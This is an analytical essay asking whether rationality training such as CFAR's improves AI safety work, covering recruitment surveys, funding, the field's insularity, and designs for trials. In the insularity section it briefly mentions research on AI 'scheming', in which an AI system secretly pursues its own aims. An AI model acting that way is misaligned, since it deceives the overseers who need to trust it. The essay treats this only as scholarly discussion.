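Bergal's main evidence is about recruitment. She starts from what people in the field call the multiplier argument, which says that if it takes only a little time to bring an equally talented friend into the field for life, the friend's career will probably achieve more than you would by working directly for that time. The argument requires that people can reliably change others' careers, and Bergal thinks her team's surveys show that they can.

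In 2020 and 2023, the team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the second survey, it asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
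|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |
| ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers | 2% |
| MATS | 2% |

Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in these figures. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about. Respondents also knew that a funder was running the survey, which may have made them think of its grantees. The answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

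CFAR isn't in the published table, whose least common entries had five mentions each. Its absence may not mean much, because CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020 and people it taught earlier may have named something more recent. Yudkowsky's and Alexander's essays also contain much rationality teaching. But Yudkowsky also argues in his that AI is dangerous, and the survey can't show whether the teaching or that argument changed anyone's career.

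More fundamentally, the survey measures what people work on, not how well they do it. A conference that helped a brilliant researcher find a job would count the same as one that helped a careless researcher find one. The survey therefore couldn't detect transfer even if every respondent had become a much better thinker.

Individual stories suggest why meeting people matters so much. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub at a retreat for student AI safety groups. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he runs, wouldn't exist without MATS, which gave him time to develop a research agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, began by talking about existential risk over weekly meals in a Harvard dining hall, and says older students made sure he applied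 for things.

These stories resemble CFAR alumni's stories, but they mostly come from student groups, research programmes and retreats about AI risk. If time spent in a hot tub or a dining hall can have such effects, then seeing the same effects after a CFAR workshop isn't evidence that its lessons in reasoning caused them.

Neel Nanda's story is the closest to an example of transfer. He went to ESPR at 17 or 18, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clearer thinking and got to know people in the community. Later, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and should gather information instead of trying to be certain. After his degree, he nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but decided he was being too cautious and would learn more from a year of AI safety internships. Two of the three internships went rather badly, but he came away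 convinced that he could help and had realistic job prospects.

This looks like an application of a general rule, to try an option on a small scale before ruling it out. But the adviser had given him that rule for exactly this decision, so the transfer was very near. Nanda also told the story to Bergal, who was collecting examples of successful recruitment and says she cherry-picked them to some extent.

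The critics who replied to Bergal worried mostly about where recruits end up. One argued that efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. Bergal doubted that AI progress would have been much slower without them, and thought the world would have faced the same risks with less preparation. Another commenter cited a study of MATS alumni in which only 1.4% were working on making AI more capable, while 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently.

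If a field is wrong about which work helps, recruiting more people will get more of the wrong work done. That is why Salamon wanted CFAR to spread thinking skills instead of opinions. Figures on where alumni work can show whether a programme fills jobs in AI safety, but not whether its graduates can tell when the field is mistaken.

### Why Open Philanthropy funded CFAR

CFAR's largest published endorsement came from Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 recommended a grant of $1,035,000 over two years, including $120,000 for a summer programme in Europe for about 20 mathematically gifted teenagers. Open Philanthropy described CFAR's workshops as helping people avoid biases and make better decisions, but it was mainly interested in them because they introduced people to the effective altruism community or strengthened their ties with it.

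Open Philanthropy also thought that CFAR's management and operations fell below its usual standard. It made the grant anyway, partly because CFAR seemed to have had some success in attracting talented people to work on AI risk. It believed CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, and a summer programme appeared to have found researchers for MIRI. Open Philanthropy later reviewed MIRI and substantially lowered its estimate of how valuable those recruits were, so counting recruits without first assessing their work can be misleading.

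In a third example, the founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, had described CFAR as influential in the company's success. That would be transfer if CFAR's methods helped him make better business decisions. But Open Philanthropy's page gives no example of such a decision, and CFAR's influence could equally have come through contacts or encouragement.

In its follow-up questions on the grant, the funder asked how many alumni had changed their plans, how impressive the scholarship students were, and whether AI safety groups had found new staff or donors. It did not ask whether anyone reasoned better, though it hoped that alumni in important jobs would credit CFAR with some of their decision-making, planning or success. CFAR had itself proposed to publish figures on its alumni's changes of plan, and its count of career changes that year matched the funder's interests.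 Testing people's reasoning would have been harder and, judging by the published conditions, would not have helped CFAR renew the grant.

Open Philanthropy's choice was reasonable, since a young field needs people and someone has to bring them together. But it is weak evidence of transfer, because a funder who was sure that CFAR's classes taught nothing useful could have made the same grant for the same main reason.

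### An insular field

If rationality training works as its supporters hope, the communities that value it most should be unusually good at looking for evidence against their own views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the way the AI safety field is organized makes this harder. Researchers often live with, date and work alongside one another in a few cities. Many publish on LessWrong or in quick preprints, and much of their money comes from a small group of funders with ties to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

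David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual academic venues. These included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, not knowing how to write machine-learning papers, and being too busy. The first reason is hard to reconcile with a serious effort to find one's own mistakes, because colleagues who share an office, a funder and friends probably share many assumptions too.

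Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper warns that confirmation bias could lead worried researchers to read too much into their results, as earlier scientists did when studying language in apes. It points out that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming.

The defence of this closeness is that it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for his team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hobbhahn thinks three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Academic review isn't always a serious check, as some overworked reviewers now delegate the work to ChatGPT. Despite its faults, LessWrong offers quicker and more detailed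 discussion than traditional venues usually do.

The forecasting record gives the defence some support. An insular group can still be right, and people who worried about AI did well on most of the tests in the 2025 survey. But they greatly overestimated public concern, which is the mistake one would expect from people who mostly talk to others who share their worry. This error was on one question in one year, so it shouldn't count for much.

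Insularity is suggestive but weak evidence against transfer. Nobody has measured whether AI safety researchers show more confirmation bias than comparable scientists, and many of them have had no rationality training. The organisation of the field might also matter more than anyone's skills, since even a researcher who is excellent at testing her own ideas benefits from criticism by someone with no reason to favour them.

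### Harmful groups

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong, discusses much worse cases in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups that came out of the community and held very strange beliefs. Press reports link the best known, the Zizians, to six violent deaths. Brennan partly blames the community's founding essays, which implicitly promise an art of better thinking that can make people successful and let them shape humanity's future. Someone who believes this and is disappointed by an ordinary workshop may be easily exploited by a leader who claims to teach the real art.

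Very few people ever joined these groups, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an interest in rationality usually leads to disaster. If six groups had 20 members each (an invented figure), that would be 120 people. CFAR alone counts about 1,900 attendances at its longer programmes, and far more people have read LessWrong without going to anything.

It is weaker as a defence of the training. We can't tell whether half a dozen groups is a lot without comparing the community with others that attract young, intense people who want to change the world, and some of those have produced harmful groups too. Even a low rate would not show that rationality skills protect anyone, since most people in any community stay out of cults.

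The cases suggest that knowing about biases is not enough to keep someone safe. A person can use the same methods to defend a conclusion as to test it, and Salamon came to suspect that this happened with internal double crux. People in a closed group are especially likely to use the methods to defend their conclusions, because nobody around them has any reason to point it out.

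## Why transfer to alignment work is hard to measure

LessWrong's *Rationality verification* calls checking whether the training worked "possibly the single largest problem" for people who want to teach rationality systematically. This is harder to check in alignment work than in most jobs.

### The obstacles

Alignment research takes years to show results. Suppose a researcher takes a course in January, starts work on a new safety method in March and publishes it the next year. Other researchers may need another year or two to find out whether the method holds up, and nobody can be sure it works on far more capable AI until such systems exist. By then she will have had new colleagues and perhaps new jobs, and the course will have changed too. A study can measure an earlier outcome instead, such as whether she is still in the field after six months, but by that measure the man Salamon calls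 Bob would have counted as a success before he burnt out again.

Experts may also disagree about how good the finished work is, since they disagree about what counts as progress in alignment. One expert might give top marks to a careful study of a neural network's internals, while another thinks such studies will never make a powerful AI safe. Averaging their marks would hide this disagreement.

Success is hard to measure even for everyday decisions. In *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, Geisler and Allwood (2015) asked 175 Swedish adults about bad outcomes they might have avoided, such as divorce or bankruptcy, and about their daily hassles and satisfaction with life. People who had avoided more bad outcomes reported fewer hassles (r = −0.31), but they were not significantly more satisfied (r = 0.13). So a course might improve one kind of success and not another, and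 a trainer who chose the outcome after seeing the data could often find a good result to report.

Selection can make a useless course look effective, but it can also hide a real benefit. If a programme accepts only people who already reason well, its trainees will differ little in reasoning, and most of the differences in their later work will come from other things, such as mentors, health and luck. Reasoning skill might then be clearly related to later work among all applicants but hardly related to it among those accepted.

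Workshops give people friends and sometimes jobs, as well as lessons. Even if a lottery decides who attends, comparing attendees with people who stayed at home measures the lessons' effect together with the effect of meeting two dozen people who care about the same problem. This combined effect is all a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the workshop. But online students won't meet in person, so someone who wants to put the same lessons online needs to know the effect of the lessons alone.

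Finally, trainers who write their own tests can unintentionally teach to them by repeatedly keeping the exercises that raise scores. Arnold, who was building a training programme and its tests at the same time, saw this risk. In *Rationality Research Report*, he hoped other people would write "Holdout Questions From Holdout Domains", meaning questions from subjects he knew nothing about.

Using an existing test helps too. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) describes an American high-school history course that taught students to analyse the decisions of historical figures. The course improved their knowledge of history and their scores on a standard test of decision-making. But the test's developers were on the team that ran the study, so even this test was not fully independent.

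### Whether reasoning scores predict what happens to people

Testing people's reasoning is a useful shortcut for measuring transfer only to the extent that test scores predict what people achieve in their work.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published the best-known test for this purpose, Adult Decision-Making Competence, in 2007. Its six parts include checks of whether people ignore sunk costs and whether their confidence in 34 true-or-false answers matches the share they got right. The researchers gave it to 360 people from the Pittsburgh area, who also reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, mostly over the previous ten years. These outcomes ranged from blisters after sunburn to bankruptcy, and some counted only for people who could have experienced them, such as missing a flight for people who had flown.

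UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* reports that people with higher scores had avoided more of the bad outcomes, with a correlation of 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. But scores also had a correlation of 0.61 with Raven's Matrices, the pattern test that figured in the dispute over CFAR's measures, and 0.50 with reading comprehension, so much of the test seems to measure general ability. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that the link with outcomes remained after they controlled for both tests and socio-economic status, but they do not state in their review how much of it was left.

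The same three researchers later looked at the outcomes one by one in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). People in the top half on the test were less likely to report most of them, and the average difference was about 7.5 percentage points. However, they were significantly more likely to have had over $5,000 of credit card debt, perhaps because banks lend them more. All these events came before the test, so an eviction may have lowered someone's score by leaving them too worried to concentrate.

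A longer study, *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), reports correlations before and after controlling for ability. It used a project that had followed young Americans, many of whose fathers had drug or alcohol problems, since they were about 11. Of these, 524 took a youth version of the test at 19, and 214 people took the adult version at 30. The controls were vocabulary and a combined measure of planning, attention and self-control, both taken at the start of the project.

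| Behaviour | Correlation with test at 19, before → after controls | Correlation with test at 30, before → after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency at 14, reported by the mother | −0.33 → −0.14 | −0.20 → −0.05 |
| Number of sexual partners in the year before the age-16 survey | −0.29 → −0.16 | −0.31 → −0.15 |
| Cannabis use at 22 | −0.15 → −0.07 | −0.25 → −0.13 |
| Alcohol use at 22 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.08 → 0.05 |

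Controlling for ability reduced most of these correlations by about half, and those with delinquency by more than half. Most of the behaviour also came before the test. In this table, only the two comparisons between the test at 19 and behaviour at 22 involve later behaviour, and neither is statistically significant after the controls. Having fewer sexual partners at 16 is also a doubtful measure of good decisions, and even more doubtful as a measure of good research.

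People's overall scores were fairly stable between ages 19 and 30 (r = 0.50, or 0.33 after the controls), but their calibration scores were not (r = −0.03). Both the number of correct answers and the average level of confidence were fairly stable, so the gap between them must have changed. Forty questions may measure that gap too imprecisely, or calibration may actually change over the years. If it changes, teachers may be able to improve it, but a calibration score would still be a poor predictor of someone's work ten years later.

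Other tests do no better. Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues (*Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes*, 2015) studied 384 British adults using the cognitive reflection test, which the Paris business students took after their racing case. Scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with avoiding bad outcomes, and this was no longer significant after controlling for personality and decision-making style. Sinayev and Peters (*Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, 2015) found that skill with numbers accounted for the test's ability to predict good decisions, including self-reported financial outcomes.

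There may be no single rationality skill to measure. Erceg (2023), in *Decision-making skills and styles as predictors of managerial performance*, gave ten kinds of bias problem to 253 students and seven kinds to 210 employed people. A single common factor explained 12% of the variation in scores among the students and 22% among the employed people. Most of that factor reflected numerical ability and actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. A trainer who reports better "rationality" because trainees improved on one or two biases may therefore have changed little else.

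There is less evidence from workplaces, and it is mixed. Geisler and Allwood gave most of the decision-making test to 90 Swedish police investigators and found that scores did not significantly predict their satisfaction with life or daily hassles. Among 111 social workers, no part of the test was significantly related to avoiding bad outcomes. A study with a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about two times in three, and this one did not measure how well anyone investigated a crime or handled a case.

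Erceg came closer to measuring people's work by asking employees to rate their managers' decisions. In two studies with 250 managers in all, the more open-minded managers got better ratings, but employees who like their manager may rate everything about her highly. As Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, many of these measures also record which standards of thinking people say they accept, and someone may sincerely accept a standard without meeting it.

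### How many people a trial would need

These weak links make a direct trial very large. Suppose researchers randomly put n people in each of two groups and compare the averages. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the groups has a standard error (its typical chance error) of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

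n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect size of 0.26, the average from the classroom trials, requires about 232 people in each group. That would be enough to show that the training improved reasoning scores, but not that it improved anyone's work.

Now suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in skill raises output by 0.3 standard deviations. The effect of the training on output is then

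0.26 × 0.3 = 0.078

and each group needs about 15.7 ÷ 0.078² ≈ 2,580 people.

CFAR planned roughly 100 places for 2026. At that rate, training 2,580 people would take about 26 years. A trial with 100 trained people and 100 controls would detect an effect of 0.078 only about 9% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate expected if the training had no effect. A null result would therefore be almost no evidence against a benefit of this size.

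The calculation assumes that the study measures output without error, that nobody drops out, and that training affects output only through the measured skill. It also treats 0.3 as a causal effect, which is generous. The raw correlation in Pittsburgh was about that high, but much of it probably reflected general ability, which a short course is unlikely to change. If the effect were 0.14, the figure for delinquency after controls, each group would need about 11,850 people.

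The trial could be smaller if the course also helps people in ways the reasoning test doesn't measure, such as by getting them to drop bad projects sooner. Researchers can also reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for the quality of their earlier work. If the quality of earlier and later work has a correlation of 0.7, this cuts the number by 0.7², or about half, to around 1,320 per group.

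An effect too small to detect might still be worth paying for. If a difference of one standard deviation in output were worth $150,000 a year (an invented figure), an improvement of 0.078 standard deviations would be worth $11,700 a year, more than twice the highest price of CFAR's revived workshop. Proponents could therefore be right about the value of the training and still be unable to show it, but a workshop that does nothing would also leave its proponents without evidence.

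Claims of large effects are much easier to check. Arnold aimed to help people make plans ten times better than their current ones. If a course came anywhere near that, a trial with a few dozen people would probably be enough to detect the effect.

### Yudkowsky's three levels

How good a measure has to be depends on its use. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009) distinguishes three levels of test: reputational, experimental and organisational.

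A reputational test is a realistic contest with outsiders. Yudkowsky's example is a martial arts master who sometimes fights the masters of other schools and doesn't lose too often. A rationality school could enter its graduates in a public forecasting tournament. This would expose a school that relies on charisma and good stories. But a school could win by recruiting better people, and the result would not show which lessons had helped.

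An experimental test compares two teaching methods by randomly assigning, say, a hundred students to each. The measure can be quite rough, because individual errors mostly average out in large groups. Yudkowsky points out that asking people to rate how good they feel from 1 to 10 has worked surprisingly well in happiness research.

An organisational test has to be accurate about one person and hard to cheat, because a job or a grant depends on it. The happiness question would fail, because if a hedge fund hired the happiest applicants, every applicant would say 10. Yudkowsky warned that once people can cheat on a test, "the whole field adapts to game it". He also thought it obvious that the people who teach a skill shouldn't certify it.

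The calibration part of the decision-making test could show that a class of several hundred had improved, but an applicant could cheat on it by guessing every answer and saying she was 50% sure. Alignment organisations that want to hire good thinkers need a better test. Arnold imagined a separate service that would write and run difficult reasoning questions for their job interviews.

### Designs that could work

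A programme that turns people away could build a fair control group by choosing some of its participants at random. With 200 applicants for 40 places, for example, it could accept 20 clearly strong applicants, reject 100 clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the other 80 for the last 20 places. One such round could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, but ten rounds pooled together could detect one of about 0.23. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, but they are the ones the programme would take if it grew.

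To separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the friendships, the organisers could run two workshops of the same length in similar houses, one on reasoning methods and the other on a subject such as AI law. They would assign applicants at random from those willing to attend either. Both groups would meet people and hear about jobs, so any later difference between them would be more likely to come from what they learned.

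If a team would refuse to go without the training, everyone could take it, but at different times. Half of a policy team, chosen at random, would take the course in spring and the rest in autumn, so the autumn group would serve as controls over the summer. In the Paris study, by contrast, students picked their own training sessions. This design should cost little and be easy to accept. But the comparison ends once the autumn course begins, so it can't show what the training does over several years, and people in the spring group may pass on what they learned to colleagues in the autumn group.

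All of these designs still need an outcome to measure. These three could each be adapted to all three kinds of alignment work:

| Outcome | Technical research | Governance | Community building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind grading | Proposals for a six-month project | Memos written from the same brief | Plans for spending the same budget |
| Scored forecasts | Whether a result will hold up on a second model | Whether a bill will leave committee by June | How many course graduates will have jobs in a year |
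| Timed tasks | Improve a training script in eight hours | Find the loopholes in a draft rule in a day | Rank old applications from people whose later careers are known |

Blind grading, in which graders don't know who wrote what or who had the training, comes closest to measuring the quality of research ideas. Trained people may give themselves away by writing "crux" or putting percentages everywhere, so someone should edit those out first. Disagreement between experts also costs a lot. If two graders' marks have a correlation of only 0.3, a study with one grader per proposal would need 2,580 ÷ 0.3 = 8,600 people in each group. The reliability of the average mark from k graders is

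k × 0.3 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.3)

which is about 0.63 for four graders and brings the number down to about 4,100. It would be wise to choose graders who disagree about what alignment needs, and to publish each camp's marks separately as well as the average. A course that improved people's work only in the eyes of graders who share the trainer's views may have taught those views.

Forecasts about people's own projects can be scored within weeks and are closely related to their daily decisions. But people can partly control the outcome. A researcher who predicts a 90% chance of finishing by June can reduce the scope of her project to meet that date. She can also raise her score by choosing easy questions. A colleague should therefore write the questions, and the study should compare her forecasts with those of others who know the project. Even excellent forecasts would not show that she had chosen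 a project worth doing.

To measure general reasoning, Arnold imagined a slow version of an IQ test. Each question would take a smart person at least an hour and come from a different field, so that planning mattered and nobody could easily train for it. He rightly thought this would be very expensive. If 464 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.26, each answered eight one-hour questions, they would spend 3,712 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The test would also miss mistakes that people make only when they are off guard. One reader of his report had collected a few factual errors that smart rationalists had made and then defended when challenged, but doubted that a formal test could reproduce this.

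Timed research tasks may be the best compromise for technical work. METR has times from human experts for the software tasks it sets AI models, and someone studying a training course could use similar tasks to compare researchers who took the course with researchers who didn't. The score is often objective, the work is realistic, and earlier attempts show what a good result looks like. However, the task's designer has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as solving it, so even a large improvement would be little evidence of better research taste.

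### Testing the methods first where feedback is quick

Some people have suggested that CFAR validate its techniques outside AI research first, because feedback on alignment work takes long to arrive. Sales staff, software teams and investment analysts produce results within weeks, and there are enough of them for a trial with thousands of people. If writing down several plans does nothing for software teams, a trainer should be less confident that it will help alignment researchers.

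But a method that fails in those fields could still help in alignment, because people who get quick feedback may already have learned most of what it could teach them. A salesperson who is turned down forty times a week hardly needs a course to find out that her pitch isn't working, but a researcher who won't learn for five years that her approach has failed might need one.

A success would also leave the question open, because the method might not transfer to research that nobody knows how to frame. Yudkowsky notes that people manage to train engineers despite imperfect exams, but a collapsed bridge gives very good feedback on its designer.

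The proposal is still a sensible way to choose what to teach. CFAR kept classes partly because participants liked them, and the results of a large trial in software teams would be a much better reason to keep or drop a class. The proposal best suits ordinary habits, such as predicting how long a task will take or asking what would show that a plan is failing, and least suits research taste, which depends heavily on knowledge of the field.

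### Whether to test people alone or with AI

People now use AI for many of the things rationality trainers teach, such as making Fermi estimates, listing ten plans or arguing against the plan they prefer. By the end of 2025, AI systems had also scored slightly above human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Scores on such a test may mostly reflect the AI if people are allowed to use it, but banning it makes them work in a way that many never do at their jobs.

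Testing people alone is better for finding out what they learned, while letting them use their normal tools, including AI, is better for finding out whether the training will improve an organisation's work. The two tests could easily give different results. Training in listing alternatives might help much less when an AI lists them anyway. But a person who habitually asks what would prove her wrong may get far more out of an AI than someone who asks it to polish her first idea, especially if the AI tends to agree with her.

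To find out whether AI changes the effect of training, a study could compare trained and untrained people both with and without AI. Detecting a difference between two effects takes many more people than detecting one effect. If training had an effect of 0.26 standard deviations without AI and none with it, a study would need about 1,860 people in total to detect the change reliably, compared with 464 to detect the effect of training without AI. The study would need fewer people if each person did some tasks with AI and some without, because researchers could then compare the same person's results under both conditions.

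AI tools also change during the study. METR's estimate of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success roughly doubled within weeks in the spring of 2026. In a two-year study, the benefit of training might seem to fade when the AI had actually caught up with it. Trained and untrained people therefore need to take each test at the same time and with the same AI version, which the researchers should record.

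AI also offers a cheap alternative that a course ought to outperform. A third group could skip the training and use an assistant that prompts them, at the start of every project, to consider what else they could do and what would change their minds. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the fortress story once someone told them it was relevant, and an assistant could provide similar reminders during real work. If the reminded group did as well as the trained one, an organisation could save the cost of the workshop, at least while its staff kept using the assistant.
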